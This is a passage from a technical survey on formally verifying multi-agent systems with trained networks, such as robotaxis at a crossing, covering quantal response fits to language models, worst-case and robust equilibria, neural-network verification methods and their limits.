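Hyland's framework also covers games with many steps, in which agents observe only part of the state and may have a wrong model of how the world works. The theorems that connect it to Nash equilibrium assume much more, including that every agent knows the game and the others' policies, but a robotaxi has neither piece of information when it meets another company's car.

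### Whether errors depend on their cost

Quantal response makes errors that lose a lot of payoff extremely rare, because the odds of an error fall exponentially with the payoff lost. At λ = 1, each additional point lost divides the odds by 2.7. In the asymmetric equilibrium, vehicle 2 would lose about 9.4 points by going, so it goes only once in 12,700 plays.

A network's errors need not follow this pattern. Suppose vehicle 2 misreads the situation in 1% of plays and goes regardless of the consequences. Vehicle 1 still goes in 88% of plays, so they collide in 0.88% of plays, about 127 times as often as the model predicts. The prediction becomes less accurate as the engineer assumes vehicle 2 is more rational. At λ = 2, the same 1% error rate would produce over 20 million times as many collisions as predicted.

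Networks that choose from a list of actions use the same formula, but with the network's outputs z in place of λU. Their choices follow quantal response only if differences in z are proportional to differences in expected payoff. Training pushes the outputs towards better actions in situations that come up often. In a situation that training almost never produced, the outputs can take any value, even if the resulting mistake is serious, as happened when KataGo lost groups.

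The errors that matter are hard to observe in testing. To show with 95% confidence that vehicles crash in at most 0.007% of plays, testers need about 43,000 plays without a crash. Quantal response avoids this work by letting an engineer estimate λ from frequent, minor errors and then calculate how rare the serious ones should be. That calculation fails if the error rate stays flat as errors become more serious.

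### How well the fits carry over

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) fitted quantal response to language models in two games. In the first, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. The second is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each earns more in any single round by defecting.

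In the bluffing game, the fitted λ for five models ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best fit for all five was zero, with upper limits of 0.002 or less. A λ of zero predicts cooperation in half the rounds, yet the models cooperated in at least 85%. The fit apparently failed because defecting scored higher in most rounds, so a positive λ would have predicted even less cooperation. Using the λ fitted to one game to predict play in the other would have given badly wrong results.

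λ should change somewhat, because it depends on the units of payoff. Recording payoffs in cents instead of dollars divides λ by 100, but no change of units can turn 1.11 into zero.

The fit may not even hold when the game is reworded. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the bluffing game in three ways without changing its payoffs. With a low number, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description and 65% to 67% under the other two, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 58% and 59% under all three. The cause of the difference isn't clear, because each figure comes from only ten games and only the original description used the word "bluff". But it can't be the payoffs, which are all that quantal response takes into account.

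Pechon-Elkins and Chun then fitted several models to some of the games and tested on the rest how well they predicted whether a player with a secret number of 3 or less would bluff. The last three columns of the table give the average probability (a geometric mean) that each method assigned to what the player did, where 50% is no better than a coin toss.

| Language model | λ from all claims | Quantal response, refitted | Equilibrium's average bluff rate for numbers up to 3 | The model's own bluff rate for numbers up to 3 |
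|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 50% | 36% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 51% | 54% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 50% | 53% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 50% | 54% | 54% |

Quantal response did hardly better than a coin flip. This isn't a clean test of the theory, because the fit used a payoff formula from a simplified version of the game, which didn't match what the players could earn. All five models are also small or fairly old. But the mismatched formula doesn't easily explain how Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed. In equilibrium, a player always bluffs with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3, but Haiku bluffed more often as its number rose, from 50% of the time with a 1 to 88% with a 3.

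A fit can also mislead when answers are recorded incorrectly. In the first version of the same study, 78% of Kimi K2's answers were empty because the model had used up its word limit on hidden reasoning, and the test software recorded each empty answer as a defection. That version described the model as defecting strategically in the prisoner's dilemma, but the fitted λ of 1.10 reflected how the software handled empty answers.

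### What a fitted model adds to a proof

The best argument for models of bounded rationality is that testers can prove them wrong. A fitted model predicts how often each action will occur, and a few hundred plays may be enough to refute it. Assuming that agents play some Nash equilibrium gives no such prediction when the game has several equilibria.

Fitted models can also describe average behaviour better than Nash equilibrium does. In the bluffing game, quantal response predicted far better than the equilibrium's exact instructions, which every language model in the table often broke, but even a coin toss beat those instructions. The equilibrium's average bluff rate of two-thirds for numbers up to 3 predicted better than quantal response for three of the five models. Each model's own measured bluff rate did at least as well as quantal response for all five. If a specification concerns only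 an average in a familiar situation, an engineer can therefore measure that average without using a theory. A theory is more useful in untested situations, but the evidence for these fits is weakest there.

In 2021, specialists in rational verification knew of no work in their field that used behavioural models of decision-making. Hyland's dissertation now covers both verification and bounded rationality, but its verification problems assume perfectly rational agents, and its chapters on bounded rationality don't return to those problems. In a small game, an engineer could already combine the two by computing every quantal response equilibrium for each plausible value of the rationality parameter λ. Each equilibrium fixes the agents' choice probabilities, so the game becomes a random process that existing software can check. In larger games, finding every equilibrium would be the main difficulty.

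The engineer could also allow for errors that are equally likely however bad their consequences. Suppose vehicle 1 always goes, and vehicle 2 follows quantal response with a λ of at least 1, except that it goes regardless in a fraction η of plays. They then collide in at most η + 1/60,000 of plays. If the tests resemble real use, about 3,000 test plays without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, that η is at most 0.1%. The bound on the collision rate is then 0.102%, nearly all of it from the test-based limit on η.

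## Guarantees against every opponent, or every opponent within a bound

An engineer can avoid having to predict a counterpart's errors by finding a winning strategy, which achieves the system's goal whatever the counterpart does. A synthesis program searches for one by solving a zero-sum game in which the counterpart's only aim is to make the system fail. The resulting guarantee covers every strategy the counterpart could play, so it holds however the counterpart was trained, even if the counterpart is a network that learned the wrong goal, has a hidden weakness or changes after an update.

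### What a winning strategy still assumes

The proof covers every strategy in the model, but the model may leave out something the counterpart can do. "Always wait" is a winning strategy for "never both go", yet vehicle 2 could still drive into a waiting vehicle. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, objects that Nash equilibrium assumes the players know every possible move, which isn't always reasonable, for example in large internet auctions. The guarantee from a winning strategy depends on the same assumption.

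The model must also describe each action's effects correctly. If vehicle 1 sometimes slides into an icy crossing when it brakes, "wait" no longer rules out a crash. For strategies that randomise, the model must also correctly describe what the counterpart can see. The earlier strategy of going with probability 1/256 in each round gets vehicle 1 across alone with probability at least 99.6%. But if vehicle 2 can predict the random draws, it can go exactly when vehicle 1 does, so that vehicle 1 never gets across alone.

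Finally, the system has to execute the strategy. If vehicle 1 is itself a network that should always wait but occasionally goes, the proof doesn't cover it.

Developers can also train a network against opponents that try to make it fail. This makes the network robust against the attacks found in training, but it isn't a proof, because a new attack may still work, as one did against KataGo. In a small game, an engineer can get a proof by fixing vehicle 1's trained strategy and using a program to compute exactly the most damaging choices vehicle 2 could make. If even those cause no violation, the trained strategy is a winning one.

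### The price of preparing for the worst

At the crossing, a vehicle can guarantee "never both go" against every opponent only by always waiting. If both vehicles do this, they avoid a crash, but neither ever crosses.

Vehicle 1 could instead maximise its guaranteed average payoff. It then goes with probability 1/13 and earns an average of 2/13 per play whatever vehicle 2 does. No strategy guarantees more. But a worst-case guarantee covers only the quantity the engineer chose, here average payoff, and this strategy still crashes in 7.7% of plays if vehicle 2 always goes.

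*Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (Randour, 2016) gives an example in which a winning strategy exists but is slow. A robotic lawnmower must keep cutting the grass forever, never run out of energy, and take no more than 10 time units per action on average. In sunshine it can mow slowly in 10 units or fast in 2, but fast mowing may wake a cat, which attacks the mower and delays it by 40 units. The synthesized controller never mows fast, because a hostile environment could send the cat every time. If the cat attacked in only 5% of attempts, mowing fast would take about 4 units on average.

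Part of this loss is avoidable. A controller could mow fast whenever it has the energy until the first attack, then switch permanently to Randour's strategy. It would still meet the specification against every environment, because a single delay doesn't change a long-run average. Nothing similar works at the crossing, because the first bad surprise there is a crash.

Brenguier and colleagues point out that often no agent has a winning strategy. Engineers therefore look for guarantees that hold against more opponent strategies than those in a single equilibrium, but not against all of them.

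### Equilibria that tolerate a few arbitrary agents

One approach is to let a few agents do anything and assume that the rest keep to their strategies. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines a (k, t)-robust equilibrium, which is both t-immune and k-resilient. As described earlier, t-immunity means that up to t agents can do anything without reducing the others' payoffs. k-resilience means that no group of up to k agents can raise any member's payoff by changing its strategies.

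Resilience matters when one company owns several agents and can coordinate them, because an ordinary Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one agent deviating alone. Immunity matters when some agents don't respond to incentives as expected. Abraham and colleagues mention the file-sharing network Gnutella, where almost 70% of users shared nothing, but the top 1% of sharing hosts provided nearly half of all responses. Perhaps the people running those hosts enjoyed sharing. Immunity is equivalent to letting an outside force choose up to t agents and replace their goals with any others, so it covers up to t networks that learned the wrong goal.

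In a bargaining game that Halpern describes, staying at the table is k-resilient for every k but not even 1-immune. If all the agents stay, each earns 2. If any leave, those who leave earn 1 and those who stay earn 0. Suppose there are 100 agents and each leaves by mistake 1% of the time. An agent that stays then finds the other 99 still there only 37% of the time and earns 0.74 on average. Leaving earns 1, so even this low error rate makes the equilibrium strategy of staying irrational for every agent.

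Robust equilibria don't always exist, and a single play of the crossing game has none. For an equilibrium to be immune, each vehicle must earn at least its equilibrium payoff whatever the other does. A vehicle in equilibrium earns at least 2/13 (about 0.15), and it can guarantee that much only by going with probability 1/13. But it isn't an equilibrium for both vehicles to do this, because either could raise its payoff from 0.15 to 1.08 by always going.

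Guarantees against every opponent within a bound are easier to find when many agents share a task. Suppose seven agents each hold a share of a secret, and any three shares reveal it. One agent that deviates for its own benefit and one that behaves arbitrarily hold only two shares between them, so they can't learn the secret. If they send false shares, the other five are enough to correct both. Halpern reports a more general result for groups in which up to k agents deviate for their own benefit and up to t behave arbitrarily. If there are more than 3k + 3t agents in total, they can replace a trusted go-between by talking among themselves, without knowing one another's goals. For k = t = 1, that means at least seven agents, as in the example.

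Brenguier (2013), in *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games*, gives another reason to want immunity. A Nash equilibrium may punish a faulty device in a way that blocks everyone, as the scheduler that stopped forever did. Immunity excludes punishments that hurt agents who kept to their strategies, though Brenguier allows those agents to lose up to a stated amount r. For long-run average payoffs, no algorithm can decide in general whether a game has such an equilibrium if strategies may use both memory and randomness. With deterministic strategies, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

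Immunity allows t agents to behave as badly as possible but requires every other agent to play its strategy exactly. That requirement is its main weakness for trained agents. If all ten networks in a system depart slightly from their strategies, t has to be ten, and no agent is left to protect. Allowing the others to lose up to r doesn't help, because every agent that departs still counts toward t.

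### Social laws and agents that plan alone

A social law restricts what all agents may do, as a traffic rule does. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, study how well such a law protects agents that otherwise ignore one another. Each agent plans as if all the others followed a simple default, such as doing nothing. Let Eᵢ be the most that agent i could earn on average if the others did follow their defaults. The system is α-robust if agent i earns at least αEᵢ when every agent follows some optimal plan of this kind.

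Without a law at the crossing, each vehicle would assume that the other waits, so both would go and crash. If a law lets vehicle 1 go only in odd rounds and vehicle 2 only in even rounds, the same planning method is safe.

Agents often have several optimal plans, and the guarantee has to cover every combination. Fernandez and colleagues compute α as follows:

1. Solve each agent's planning problem on its own and list all its optimal actions in every state.
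2. Let one hostile planner choose among the listed actions for all agents, so that agent i earns as little as possible. Call the result Fᵢ.
3. Take the smallest ratio Fᵢ/Eᵢ over all agents.

In the simplest example, two agents start in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid, and each earns 1 for reaching the other's corner. If they meet in a square, both earn 0. Without a law restricting their moves, neither can guarantee more than 0 against a hostile partner. If the law allows only clockwise moves, each can guarantee 1.

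This covered set is larger than a single equilibrium because the agents needn't agree on which optimal plans to use. But each must act optimally in every state, including states its own plan would never reach, and few trained networks do. Fernandez and colleagues suggest also allowing any action worth at most β less to an agent than its best one. Even a small β can make the guarantee worthless. Suppose agents in the two-by-two grid may stand still, and a reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay, as in the paper's experiments. With β = 0.01, standing still is allowed in every state. One agent can then stay in its corner for two steps, so the other runs into it, and the guaranteed payoff falls from 1 to 0.

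### Treating a counterpart's errors as uncertain probabilities

Two papers from early 2026 present methods for verifying games in which the probabilities of moving from one state to another are known only approximately. An engineer can apply these methods to a trained counterpart by treating it as part of the environment. If vehicle 2 goes with a probability between 10% and 20% in a given state, the chance of a crash when vehicle 1 also goes in that state is in the same range. The verification program then uses the worst value in each range.

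In *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) add an imaginary player called nature, which chooses the probabilities. In a zero-sum game, nature joins the opponent, and methods for ordinary two-player games still work. These checks took at most about twice as long as those with exact probabilities, even for models with over two million states.

If the players have separate goals, nature chooses the uncertain probabilities to minimise their total payoff, and the strategies must remain an equilibrium for every choice allowed. Such an equilibrium may not exist, and looking for one is much slower. In a test where two robots had to reach their goals without colliding, the largest version took 48 minutes instead of 9 seconds. An uncertainty of 0.01 in each probability lowered the sum of the robots' chances of success from 1.55 to 1.50 over 4 steps, and from 0.49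 to 0.40 over 12.

A counterpart's errors fit this format only if its behaviour depends on a state that the model records and somebody knows a valid range for each state. Suppose vehicle 2 normally waits but goes after one odd sequence of 20 moves. If the model records only the last move, the range for the state after that sequence has to include both "never goes" and "always goes", and the check becomes an ordinary worst-case analysis. If the model records all 20 moves, the range can be narrow for almost every state, but the number of states becomes enormous.

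He and Parker also require every transition either to be impossible or to have a probability above some positive minimum. This rules out a range such as "between 0 and 0.001", which is the natural way to describe a mistake that a network may or may not make. Replacing 0 with a tiny positive number makes little difference over a few rounds, but it can reverse the answer for an endless run, as with strategies close to an equilibrium.

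*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) doesn't have this restriction. It lets every probability shift by up to ε, so events that the original model ruled out can become possible. In its example, two companies share a river, and in the original model the water quality drops by one level whenever both discharge wastewater. With ε = 0.05, the quality may sometimes drop by two levels at once.

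Berthon and colleagues also study linked errors. In He and Parker's model, nature chooses the error separately for each state and each combination of actions, which is too pessimistic for a network that goes slightly too often everywhere. Berthon and colleagues can describe such a network with one unknown number that appears in many probabilities. Checking whether every strategy reaches a target often enough takes polynomial time when errors are independent. With a fixed number of shared unknowns, the problem is in both NP and co-NP, so "yes" and "no" answers both have short certificates, but no polynomial-time method is known in general. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments.

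### The distance bound

If an engineer knows how far a counterpart can depart from a reference strategy, the bound given earlier for collisions in repeated plays of the crossing game extends to any game, without any new model checking. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. At the crossing, it is simply the difference in the probability of going. Suppose that after every possible history, the counterpart's distribution is within δ of the reference. Then, over T steps,

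P(violation with the counterpart) ≤ P(violation with the reference) + Tδ.

The proof imagines two copies of the game, one with the real counterpart and one with the reference:

1. In each step, both copies use the same random draws for everything except the counterpart's action. If their histories are identical so far, all the other agents therefore act identically.
2. Two distributions within δ of each other can share their randomness so that they give the same action with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if one vehicle goes with probability 0.15 and the other with probability 0.151, draw a number between 0 and 1 and let each go if the number is below its own probability. They act differently only if the number falls between 0.15 and 0.151.
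3. As long as the actions have been the same, so have the histories, and the argument applies again in the next step. The chance that the copies differ at any point in T steps is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ, which is at most Tδ.
4. If they never differ, the property fails in both copies or in neither.

With δ = 0.001 and T = 100, the probability of a violation rises by at most 10 percentage points. The more exact expression in step 3 gives 9.5 points, and no better bound is possible in general. For example, if vehicle 1 always goes and the reference vehicle 2 always waits, replacing vehicle 2 with one that goes with probability 0.001 in each round raises the probability of a crash within 100 rounds from zero to the full 9.5%.

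The bound gives no information once T reaches 1/δ, so it is uninformative over an endless run for any δ above 0. To limit the added risk to 1% over a million steps, δ would have to be at most 0.00000001.

The bound requires no assumptions about goals or payoffs, and it covers a case that immunity does not cover, in which every agent departs slightly from its strategy. The distances add up, so for ten counterparts with δ = 0.001 each, the risk over ten steps rises by at most 10 percentage points.

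### Why tests can't establish δ

The proof assumes that δ holds after every history that can occur, but it also works with an average. If δ varies between histories, the added risk is at most the sum of the average δ at each step, taken over the histories that arise. A large deviation after a rare history then adds little risk, and testers can estimate the average by watching ordinary play.

Like any measured failure rate, that estimate is valid only for the mix of histories in the tests. Suppose vehicle 2 waits except after one particular sequence of 20 moves by vehicle 1. A test partner that chooses its moves by coin flips has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing this sequence in any given 20 rounds. A partner that knows the sequence can produce it every time, which raises the average δ after those rounds from about one in a million to 1, although vehicle 2's network hasn't changed.

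In very short encounters, testers can allow for this. With two moves to choose from, any given sequence of T moves is at most 2ᵀ times as likely with a hostile partner as with one that flips coins. The hostile partner can therefore raise the failure rate by at most that factor. Showing with 95% confidence that no partner can cause failures in more than 1% of encounters takes:

| Rounds per encounter | Test encounters needed, all without a failure |
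|---|---|
| 7 | About 38,000 |
| 20 | About 310 million |
| 100 | About 4 × 10³² |

If vehicle 2 is deterministic, testers can instead try each of the million possible 20-move sequences once. Neither method works for 100 rounds. If a network also takes camera images as input, even a single round has far more possible histories than any test could include.

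## Verifying the counterpart's network itself

Testers can't try every history that a counterpart might meet, but anyone who has its network can calculate what it will do. If an engineer knows the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) and they stay fixed, the engineer can put the network into the model like any other program and drop every assumption about the counterpart's goal or rationality. Only vehicle 1 then has choices left, so finding a strategy for it becomes a single-agent planning problem. If vehicle 1's policy is also fixed, no choices remain, and an ordinary model checker can examine the runs. The covered set contains only the strategy that the network computes.

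### A small network at the crossing

Suppose vehicle 2's network has two inputs. Input a is 1 if vehicle 1 went in the last round and 0 if it waited, and b is the same for vehicle 2. The network computes

z = 1 − 2 · ReLU(b − a),

and vehicle 2 goes if z > 0. ReLU(x), the "rectified linear unit" found in many networks, equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Last round | z | Vehicle 2's next move |
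|---|---|---|
| Neither went | 1 | Goes |
| Only vehicle 1 went | 1 | Goes |
| Only vehicle 2 went | −1 | Waits |
| Both went | 1 | Goes |

As before, vehicle 1 goes only in the round just after vehicle 2 has gone. The two vehicles therefore alternate, starting with vehicle 2 in round 1, and the system never reaches the last row of the table. The other three rows form an inductive invariant, a set of situations that includes the start, contains no violation, and is never left by any step. "Never both go" therefore holds over an endless run, which no bound on small errors could establish.

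A contract requiring vehicle 2 never to go twice in a row, whatever vehicle 1 does, would have failed here, because this vehicle 2 goes again after a crash. It keeps the rule only with a suitable vehicle 1. If vehicle 1 always goes, the two vehicles crash in every round.

The engineer can also use the table to look for a better strategy for vehicle 1. Vehicle 2 waits only after it has gone alone, so vehicle 1 can cross safely at most every second round, which its present strategy already achieves.

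### Turning a network into inequalities

With more inputs, nobody can write out the table, and a solver has to search it indirectly. For each ReLU with input x and output y, the engineer adds a variable δ that is either 0 or 1, picks a number M larger than |x| can ever be, and writes

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ Mδ, y ≤ x + M(1 − δ).

These constraints force y = x when δ = 1 and y = 0 when δ = 0. The rest of the network is linear, so the whole network can be written as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a standard kind of optimisation problem. To prove that vehicle 2 waits after going alone, the engineer adds a = 0, b = 1 and z > 0 and looks for a solution. None exists, because x is then 1, which forces z = −1.

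The same method covers imprecise sensors. If each input may be off by up to 0.2, then b − a is at least 0.6 and z is at most −0.2, so vehicle 2 still waits. The proof fails once the errors can exceed 0.25.

Verifying a neural network is NP-hard in general, and each ReLU can double the number of cases to check. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classes most of the mature tools as step-wise. These tools check whether a network can choose a bad action in a given set of situations, but not what happens next. A policy that passes at every step can still cause an accident if its errors add up.

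Some tools map every situation in which the network chooses the bad action. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact map took 6,352 seconds for a network from an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, while a sampling method covered 90.5% of the bad region in 0.3 seconds. The sampling method works well for debugging, but the 9.5% it missed could contain the unusual situation that an opponent will look for.

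### Several networks in closed loop

To check a whole run, the solver has to combine the networks with a model of how the vehicles move. One approach starts from the initial positions and calculates where the vehicles could be after each step. It tends to fail for good drivers because, if a vehicle may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, a convex region that contains both paths also contains the obstacle.

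*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) works backwards from collisions instead. Its method, ReBAR, computes a set containing every relative position from which two vehicles' networks would bring them into a collision in the next step. If every position in that set is already a collision, then by induction, vehicles that start apart can never collide.

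They tried it on two vehicles whose networks had learned to imitate a standard collision-avoidance algorithm. The networks copied the algorithm closely, with a mean squared error of 0.001, yet the proof failed. ReBAR took 11 seconds to find a region of relative positions from which the vehicles might collide. The region made sense because it lay where the vehicles' routes to their goals cross. Simulations confirmed that some of these positions do lead to collisions, so a low average error again did not rule out dangerous cases.

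For larger groups, ReBAR-MA checks each pair of agents separately. The calculation for one pair places no limits on the other agents' positions, so its result doesn't depend on their networks. Dong and colleagues ran ReBAR-MA on up to ten agents, but these agents hadn't learned to avoid one another, so the experiment measures the method's speed and does not prove any group safe.

ReBAR's networks have no memory. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) handles recurrent networks, which carry numbers over from one step to the next, and accepts any LTL formula. Its method first computes upper and lower limits on the network's values step by step, which is fast but imprecise. In one of the paper's examples, these limits allow an output of 3 after three steps, although the exact output is always 0. If the limits don't settle whether the formula holds,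 the method solves an MILP, using the limits to fix the δ of every ReLU whose input can't change sign.

For runs with no time limit, the program searches for an inductive invariant like the one at the crossing. For each of four limits on the pole's angle, it took less than 12 seconds to prove that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart forever. With a single layer of 32 units, two of the four checks hadn't finished after 10,000 seconds, so size alone doesn't predict the difficulty. These proofs cover one agent and a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics. With two or four agents, Hosseini and colleagues checked only requirements with a time limit, such as reaching a landmark within a few steps and staying there. Verification time grew almost exponentially with that limit.

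*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) verifies recurrent networks, including those for teams of agents that push a box together, but its guarantees are probabilistic rather than certain. Marzari and colleagues still list multi-agent systems, especially competitive ones, among the open problems.

### What no algorithm can decide

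Searching for an invariant may fail even if the system is safe, and a better program can't fix this completely. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU network in a loop with its surroundings, whether the system ever reaches a bad state.

Their proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers of any size. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 unless the counter is at zero, or jump to another line if the counter is at zero. Schilling and Zimmermann built a network that takes the line number and the two counters as inputs and outputs their values after the next instruction. Subtraction, for example, is ReLU(c − 1). The surroundings only have to feed the outputs back in as the next inputs. If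 the bad state is "the machine has reached its last line", an algorithm that decided safety would also decide whether the machine eventually stops, and no algorithm can do that for every such machine.

A network with six hidden layers is enough for this, and so is one with a single wide hidden layer. Replacing the network with a decision tree doesn't help in general, because Schilling and Zimmermann had already built the same machine from a tree.

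For some kinds of surroundings, a search through longer and longer runs will eventually find any collision that can happen, but it may never end if there is none. Guaranteeing an answer requires restricting the problem. Hosseini and colleagues proved that the problem is decidable if the formula covers a fixed number of steps and everything in the model is piecewise linear. It is also decidable if the system has finitely many states, as the crossing does. Every real computer has finitely many states, but three 32-bit numbers already allow about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations.

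### Asking the network about one state at a time

In a small finite game, the verifier doesn't need to look at the weights. The method in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) starts from the initial state, gets a move from the network whose turn it is, adds only the states reachable by that move, and repeats. This produces a Markov chain, and existing software computes the probability of any event in it.

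Modeling only the moves the networks would make can leave far fewer states to check. In the last phase of a simplified Pokémon battle between two networks, the model with every legal move had 31.5 million states and didn't fit in the computer's memory, while the model with only the networks' moves had 6,720. A complete battle was still too large, and the run hadn't finished after 24 hours. In another game, three networks collected coins on a 4-by-4 grid, and the check found a 36% probability that they would collide.

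Gross's program always takes the action that a network rates most probable. If the network samples its actions when it plays, the check leaves out its rare mistakes. The model can include the sampling probabilities, but it must then also include everything that could follow from each mistake.

This method hardly depends on the network's size, so it works even for language models. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) write each state as a short prompt and read the action from the answer. One of their tasks is to cross a slippery 4-by-4 grid without falling into a hole. The open models they tested generally did worse than smaller networks trained for the task. The method requires the model to forget earlier moves and always give the same answer to the same prompt. They fixed the random seed to make the answers repeatable.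 The result covers the model only with that prompt wording and seed. Given how much a rewording changed Claude Sonnet 5's bids, the check should be repeated whenever the prompt changes.

### Any number of identical agents

A company's fleet consists of copies of one network, and the number of copies changes. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, proves properties for every number of copies at once. In the paper's model, an agent's next state depends on which actions occurred in the round, but not on how many agents chose each. One abstract agent can therefore represent all the agents that the property doesn't mention. It records which states at least one of them occupies.

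The example is a colony that needs a guard. An agent loses 2 points of health by guarding and regains 1 by resting, and if nobody guards, every agent loses 3. The network determines from an agent's health whether the agent can volunteer, and a volunteer may then guard or rest. The check showed that two agents can still be alive after three, four or five steps in any colony of three or more, but not in a colony of two. The stronger property, that the agents survive whatever the volunteers choose, fails after one step because all the volunteers may rest.

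This model fits traffic badly because it doesn't distinguish how many vehicles take each action. With three vehicles at a crossing, "go" and "wait" both occur whether one vehicle goes or two do, so the model can't represent damage that happens only when two go together.

### Checking a decision tree instead

If a network is too complicated to check directly, an engineer can distill it, which means training a simpler program to copy it, and then check the copy. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) does this for drones that search for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid and send each other messages. The decision tree copied from each drone's network has about 1,800 yes-or-no questions and chose the same action as the network in 97.9% of test situations. With five drones, the trees met 16 of 18 requirements,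 and the calculated probability of a collision during a 200-step flight was 0.3%, below the 1% limit.

That figure applies only to the trees. Farooq and Iqbal extend it to the networks using the distance bound from the previous section. Tree and network disagree in 2.1% of situations, so over 200 steps the bound on the networks' collision probability is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Because this is above 1, the bound gives no information, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To keep the bound below 1%, the tree would have to agree with the network in more than 99.9965% of situations.

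The 0.3% isn't a strict bound for the trees either. The check covers two drones at a time and estimates the behaviour of the rest from simulations. Farooq and Iqbal put the error at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair. Five drones form ten pairs, so the total could be 1.1%. With seven drones it could be 2.1%, although Farooq and Iqbal describe the worst case as well below 1%.

The best evidence about the networks comes from simulating them directly. They collided in 0.2% of 10,000 simulated flights, which makes a rate above 1% very unlikely under the same starting conditions. This evidence doesn't depend on the trees. The trees are useful because an engineer can read them, for example to find out which questions lead to a collision.

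The bound would be more useful with more accurate copies. Limiting drones to a fixed set of messages helps. The drones in the main experiment choose each message from 128 codes, and agreement fell to about 85% for drones that send continuous signals. The distillation itself could also produce a proof. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites a 2022 method by Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez that distils policies with formal guarantees.

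### Size, access and retraining

The table gives the largest multi-agent systems in these experiments.

| Method | Networks | Agents | Runs covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 2 hidden layers of 20 neurons | 10 | Endless, if the proof succeeds | 200–320 seconds per pair |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 2 recurrent layers of 8 units | 4 | Time limits of up to 9 steps | Almost exponential in the limit |
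| Kouvaros and colleagues | 2 hidden layers of 4 neurons | Any number | Up to 6 steps | Up to 37 minutes; some unfinished after an hour |
| Gross | 2 to 4 layers of 256 neurons | Over 100 | Endless, with few reachable states | Up to 7 minutes |
| Farooq and Iqbal | Trees in place of networks | 7 | 200 steps | 3 hours 46 minutes |

The first three methods analyse the weights of networks with at most 40 hidden neurons, whereas language models have billions of weights. Language models also contain operations that aren't piecewise linear, which Marzari and colleagues count among the unsolved cases. Gross's method doesn't analyse the weights, but it needs a game with few states, and a language model that remembers a negotiation is in a new state after every message.

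Access may be a bigger obstacle than size. A robotaxi company has little reason to give its network to a competitor. Querying the network one move at a time requires only its outputs, not its weights, but it takes a great many queries. If the owner won't allow even that, it can verify the network itself and publish a contract that others rely on. Whoever does the verification must also confirm that the network on the road is the one the proof covers.

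Each retraining invalidates the proof. In the small network above, the weight of 2 could fall to 1 without changing any decision, but at 0.9, vehicle 2 goes again after going alone, and the vehicles crash in round 2. The size of a change in the weights is therefore a poor guide to its effect. An engineer can sometimes prove the property for a range of weights, here any weight of at least 1, but retraining a large network usually changes all its weights at once.

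Otherwise someone has to repeat the check. ReBAR-MA works in pairs, so replacing one of ten networks means rechecking 9 of the 45 pairs, which would take about 48 minutes if done one after another. If the update arrives while the vehicles are driving, the new proof must also start from every situation the old network could have left them in. If a network keeps learning on the road, its weights keep changing, so the model would also have to include the learning rule.

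### Agents that read each other's source code

Game theorists had earlier considered agents that do this checking themselves. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that can read the other player's program. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit the program "cooperate if the other program's text is identical to mine, otherwise defect". If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither gains by submitting something else. But if the two texts differ by even one space, both programs defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues removed this weakness in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) with FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

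Two FairBots cooperate even if their source code differs. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P has a proof, both will find it and cooperate, so P is true, and the proof system can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if P has a proof, then P" also proves P. The faulty circular rule for contracts looks similar, but it started from "if P, then P", which is true of any statement.

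Comparing texts doesn't work for trained networks, because networks from separate training runs have different weights even if they drive in the same way. It also fails between a network and its own next version. FairBot would need a proof of what the network does when it meets FairBot, and current methods can produce one only for small networks or small games. If FairBot finds no proof, it defects, even against a network that would have cooperated. The network would also need an input for the other agent's code and a reason to base its action on what it can prove about that code, and ordinary training provides neither.

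## Monitoring assumptions and restricting actions at runtime

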